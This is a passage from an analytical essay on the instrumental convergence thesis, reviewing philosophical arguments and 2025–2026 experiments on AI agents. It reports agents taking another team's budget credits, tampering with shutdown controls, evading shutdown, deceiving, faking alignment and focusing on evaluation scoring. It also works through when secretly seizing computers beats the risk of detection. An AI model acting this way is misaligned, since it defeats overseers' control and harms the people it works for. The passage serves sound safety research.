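Tarsney considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so agents may still tend to seek power overall. This is reasonable if we know nothing, but we usually know something about how people trained a system and what they trained it to do. Tarsney accepts that future systems may have benign or unambitious values, but he points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent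 would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. Someone can therefore agree with Thorstad that power-seeking has not been shown to be likely and still want precautions.

Thorstad bases his optimism partly on language models' moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. This suggests that designers need not spell out every moral limit for such a model. But it is weak evidence of what an agent would do, because the model was only answering a question about a plan, not carrying one out.

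### Necessities of an imposed end

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that the instrumental convergence thesis applies to language models. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so natural selection has given them a drive to survive. Language models have no such drive, and they get their goals from users' prompts. He also argues that an intelligence without values to determine what is relevant could never compute a realistic utility function, because there are too many possibilities to consider.

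This second argument counts against perfect optimisers like those in Turner and colleagues' theorem. But an agent can notice that it needs electricity without evaluating every possible future, just as the doctor can notice that she needs money. The absence of a survival drive is not decisive either, because Bostrom did not assume one in his argument for survival, and a goal from a prompt can still require the agent to keep running until it has finished.

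Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains instrumental goals using Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have a source of change within themselves, and artefacts, which do not. An oak grows by its own nature. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but its purpose comes from the people who make and use it. Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and use.

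Aristotle called something *hypothetically* necessary if a certain end cannot be achieved without it. A bed has to be flat and stable for people to sleep on it, for example, though nothing about wood itself requires this. Similarly, if designers give a system a distant goal where resources are scarce, the system may need to acquire resources even though nobody asked it to.

Fourie contrasts this with accidental results. In Aristotle's example, a man happens to meet his debtor at the market and is repaid, though neither went there for that purpose. Similarly, an AI system's training, a user's request and some feature of the network can combine to produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a subordinate end, even though the system's imposed end did not require it.

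One way to test why a system gathers resources is to give it an end that does not require them. It should stop if it gathered them because its earlier end required them, but it may continue if the behaviour is an accident of training. In an experiment Thorstad describes, an agent learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests in places with many keys. It kept collecting keys beyond what its task required, as the retired sailor still longs for the sea.

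Fourie concludes that designers should manage such goals rather than expect to eliminate them, because they are ordinary features of complex artefacts, not bugs. This seems right about instrumental goals as a class, since any system that works towards a distant end will need something along the way, and nobody can foresee every accident. But designers may still be able to eliminate a particular instrumental goal. Fourie himself suggests making systems plan less far ahead, so that they have less need to acquire resources or preserve themselves. If that removes the need altogether, it eliminates the goal.

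"Necessity" is also too strong a word for much of what Bostrom lists. The chess robot needs some electricity, but a second power station would only be useful. Even when something is hypothetically necessary, the agent may fail to do it. A house needs beams to stand, but a bad builder may leave them out.

### What adopting a convergent end requires

An agent adopts a subordinate end for its usefulness only if it has an end that the means would serve and guides its actions by their expected results. It also has to notice the connection, which Bostrom thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to do. The means has to be better than the alternatives once the agent has considered the drawbacks, including damage to its other ends. An agent may also refuse a means outright, as Patty refused to blackmail the dean.

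Suppose a machine has a 90 per cent chance of finishing a research project with the computers it has. It could secretly take over more computers, which would raise its chance to 99 per cent if nobody noticed. But there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody would notice and end the project. Taking the computers would therefore give it a 79.2 per cent chance of success (0.8 × 0.99), so it should not take them, even if finishing the project is its only goal. If its present chance were only 50 per cent, it should take them.

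Extra computers would help with the project in both cases, but only in the second would they be worth the risk of stealing them. A designer who wanted to prevent the theft could give the machine enough computers to begin with, make theft easier to detect, or give the machine other ends that theft would damage. If the machine already had a 90 per cent chance of success, it would gain by stealing only if the risk of discovery were below one in eleven.

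## What tests of AI agents show about subordinate ends

The convergence thesis is about agents that have ends and reason about how to reach them. Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI agents do this and keep at it, and whether they adopt the subordinate ends that the thesis predicts. Such an AI agent is usually a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text, combined with software that lets it take actions and see the results.

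### Three explanations for one action

Suppose an agent with a research task takes over more computers than its users gave it. It may have worked out that the task requires them, which would make getting computers a subordinate end. Training may instead have rewarded it for gathering resources so often that it now does so regardless of the task. Or it may be imitating the many stories it has read about machines that seize power.

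As with Fourie's accidental results, we can learn more by seeing what happens when extra computers stop being useful:

| Explanation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| It derived the end from its task | Stop taking computers |
| Training left a disposition | Carry on, at least where the situation resembles its training |
| It is imitating text | Carry on or stop depending on how the situation is worded |

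Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, to tell goal-directed actions from habits. They train a person or animal to act for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the action stops. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to run this test on a language-model agent, either by setting the reward to zero without telling the agent or by telling it that the outcome is now worthless. The paper warns that behaviour alone proves little, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways.

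The explanations can be true together, since training may leave an agent inclined to work out means. The agent may also have misunderstood. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that a model might delete important material because its instructions conflict.

### Whether agents use the abilities they have

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measured it like this:

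goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

Suppose that stacking two blocks at random gives a tower 15 cm high on average, and that an agent averages 16.2 cm when it could average 16.8 cm by using all its skill. Its score is its gain over random stacking divided by the gain it could have made, which is 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67. A clumsy agent can score 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

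Everitt and colleagues estimated the result an agent would get if it fully used its abilities. They tested each ability separately and then simulated an agent that combined them. The tasks used three to five imaginary blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. Agents could measure a block any number of times, but each reading contained a random error.

| Task | What the agent had to do | Abilities tested separately |
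|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the tallest two | Estimating height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them, picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, despite random slips and distracting text | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
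| Combined | Do all this with blocks of unknown height | All five |

Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall somewhat short whenever they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring the heights was only a step towards building something. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro acted like the doctor who believes that she needs a survey and never starts one. It measured each block once, said it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

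Longer conversations do not fully explain the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

The models did derive a subordinate end from the task, since they measured blocks in order to choose among them. It is less clear why they stopped early. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly, a habit that would compete with accuracy. Imitation could have the same effect, because people rarely write down ten measurements of one block. Making the readings noisier could test these explanations. An agent reasoning from its end should then measure more often,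 while one following a habit of brevity or a copied pattern should measure about as often as before.

The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model was already holding back when tested on height alone, the researchers underestimated its ability, so its score is too high.

### Agents in 2026

Later agents can keep going for longer, but their persistence still has limits. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect a set number of different valid items and checked the count with a separate program. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.4, completed many of the 50-item tasks. When the target was 100, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition.

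An agent that stops at 80 may have lost count, training may have made it too ready to announce that it has finished, or it may be copying the way people conclude a report. Showing it the true count would help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that still had the end and had only lost count should go back to work.

Persistence may also come partly from the software around the model, which can keep a list of the remaining work. According to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), measuring how much the model and that software each contribute to the ability to do long tasks is an open problem.

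Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to a devaluation test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate grid mazes. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key every time. In others there was no door, so the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves in those mazes took it towards the key.

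Most of the key-fetching therefore depended on the key's usefulness, as expected if the agent derived the subordinate end from its task. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the rest comes from associations the model acquired in training, such as between keys and progress in games. If so, renaming the key "a grey stone" while keeping its function should remove the useless detours but not the useful ones. If the agent instead tends to pick up any object that might open something, the useless detours would continue after the renaming.

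The researchers also looked for plans inside the model by training small decoders to predict its moves from its internal activity. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66 per cent of the time, using activity from just before the model acted. Using activity from before the model began reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in about 7 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The model therefore seems to represent some of its route in advance, but the decoders could recover little of it. On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the maze had matched the map that the researchers decoded from its activity, so many of its mistakes were reasonable given that map.

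### Scoring what a model writes

InstrumentalEval, a test that He and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the convergence thesis more directly. It has 76 tasks in six groups, which cover evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour in question. The *instrumental rate* is the percentage of answers that score at least 0.5.

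In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) examined whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, a question He and colleagues had asked. Alparslan and colleagues tested 16 saved versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different points in its training, with GPT-4o as the main judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the second. The model's developers had trained it first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

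| Version | Answers GPT-4o counted, out of 76 | Instrumental rate | Agreement between judges | Agreement if the second judge had counted none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% | 61.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 600 | 24 | 31.6% | 69.7% | 68.4% |
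| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% | 88.2% |

The rate rose until early in the reinforcement learning, then fell below its starting level. It also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, though Alparslan and colleagues tested only that model's first and last versions. On this evidence, reinforcement learning does not steadily increase such answers.

But the result depends heavily on one judge. The two judges agreed on 68.75 per cent of answers on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. The last column of the table shows that a second judge that never found the behaviour would have agreed with GPT-4o almost as often. The average gap between the judges' scores also matches GPT-4o's average score for both the first version (0.303) and the last (0.224), as we would expect if Gemini had scored nearly everything at zero. These figures do not prove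 that Gemini did this, but they suggest that only GPT-4o's scores rose and fell.

Even if the judges had agreed, they would have been scoring only what the model wrote. One task describes climate sceptics who might disrupt a conference and asks the model to include steps "that humans may not immediately notice". A model that suggests such steps has answered the question without adopting an end. A single written answer cannot show whether the model would hold to an end in the ways Bratman described.

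The wording of the prompt can also change the rate greatly. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), one model's rate on InstrumentalEval was 81.69 per cent when a short addition to the prompt encouraged such behaviour and 2.82 per cent when the addition discouraged it. This fits imitation, but it does not rule out the other explanations, because an agent that takes its ends from its instructions should also respond to an instruction to avoid certain means.

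Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Alignment Pretraining* that models can pick up such behaviour from text. They trained models from scratch on different amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse, and extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

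For OLMo-3, the fall may reflect a disposition acquired in training, since rewarding correct mathematics does little to encourage writing about avoiding shutdown. That does not explain the earlier rise. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, or pieces of words, so a later version that reasoned for longer might have run out of room before it reached its plan. Researchers could test whether any of the answers depended on the usefulness of deception or copying by rewriting each task so that neither would help, while keeping the tone the same.

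### What agents do when a shortcut stops helping

Tests of behaviour have often used dramatic situations, such as telling an agent that it is about to be replaced. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two such studies of self-preservation. In one, a harmful action was the only way for the agent to preserve its goal, so the agent may just have been solving the problem the scenario posed. The review concludes that the evidence is not yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

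In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested agents on more ordinary office work and scored their actions rather than what they wrote. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent trying to keep a cloud service running could take credits from another team's budget, and an agent finishing an analysis could tamper with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent).

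The conditions varied whether the shortcut was allowed and whether it was any use. Four of them, with 210 runs each, matter most here:

| Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden but useful | Works | 4 |
| Forbidden but useful | Blocked | 37 |
| Allowed and useful | Works | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | Works | 1 |

The drop from 17 to 1 is the best evidence so far that agents derive some subordinate ends from their tasks. Imitation explains the drop less well, because agents acting out stories about desperate machines should have taken the shortcut more often when the prompts were more dramatic. Raising the stakes and adding existential language made almost no difference.

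Training also affects whether a model takes the shortcut. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, although it was equally useful to all of them. When the official procedure left a budget 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the problem and left the task unfinished, while Z.ai's GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4.

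This supports only part of the convergence thesis. The agents sought resources or kept a machine running when doing so helped with a short task a user gave them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. Their tasks were also too short to show whether an agent would seek resources for later projects.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation with the evaluation organisation METR into the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Greenblatt reports that OpenAI agents in the attack seemed driven mainly by wanting to understand how their evaluation was scored. They may have wanted this as a means to scoring well, which would make it a subordinate end, or because training that rewarded high scores had left them disposed to want it. Imitation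 seems less likely to explain such a specific interest, but the evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may copy familiar ways of explaining an action. Repeating the evaluation in a secure setting, after telling the agents that nobody would use the score, would help to distinguish the first two explanations.
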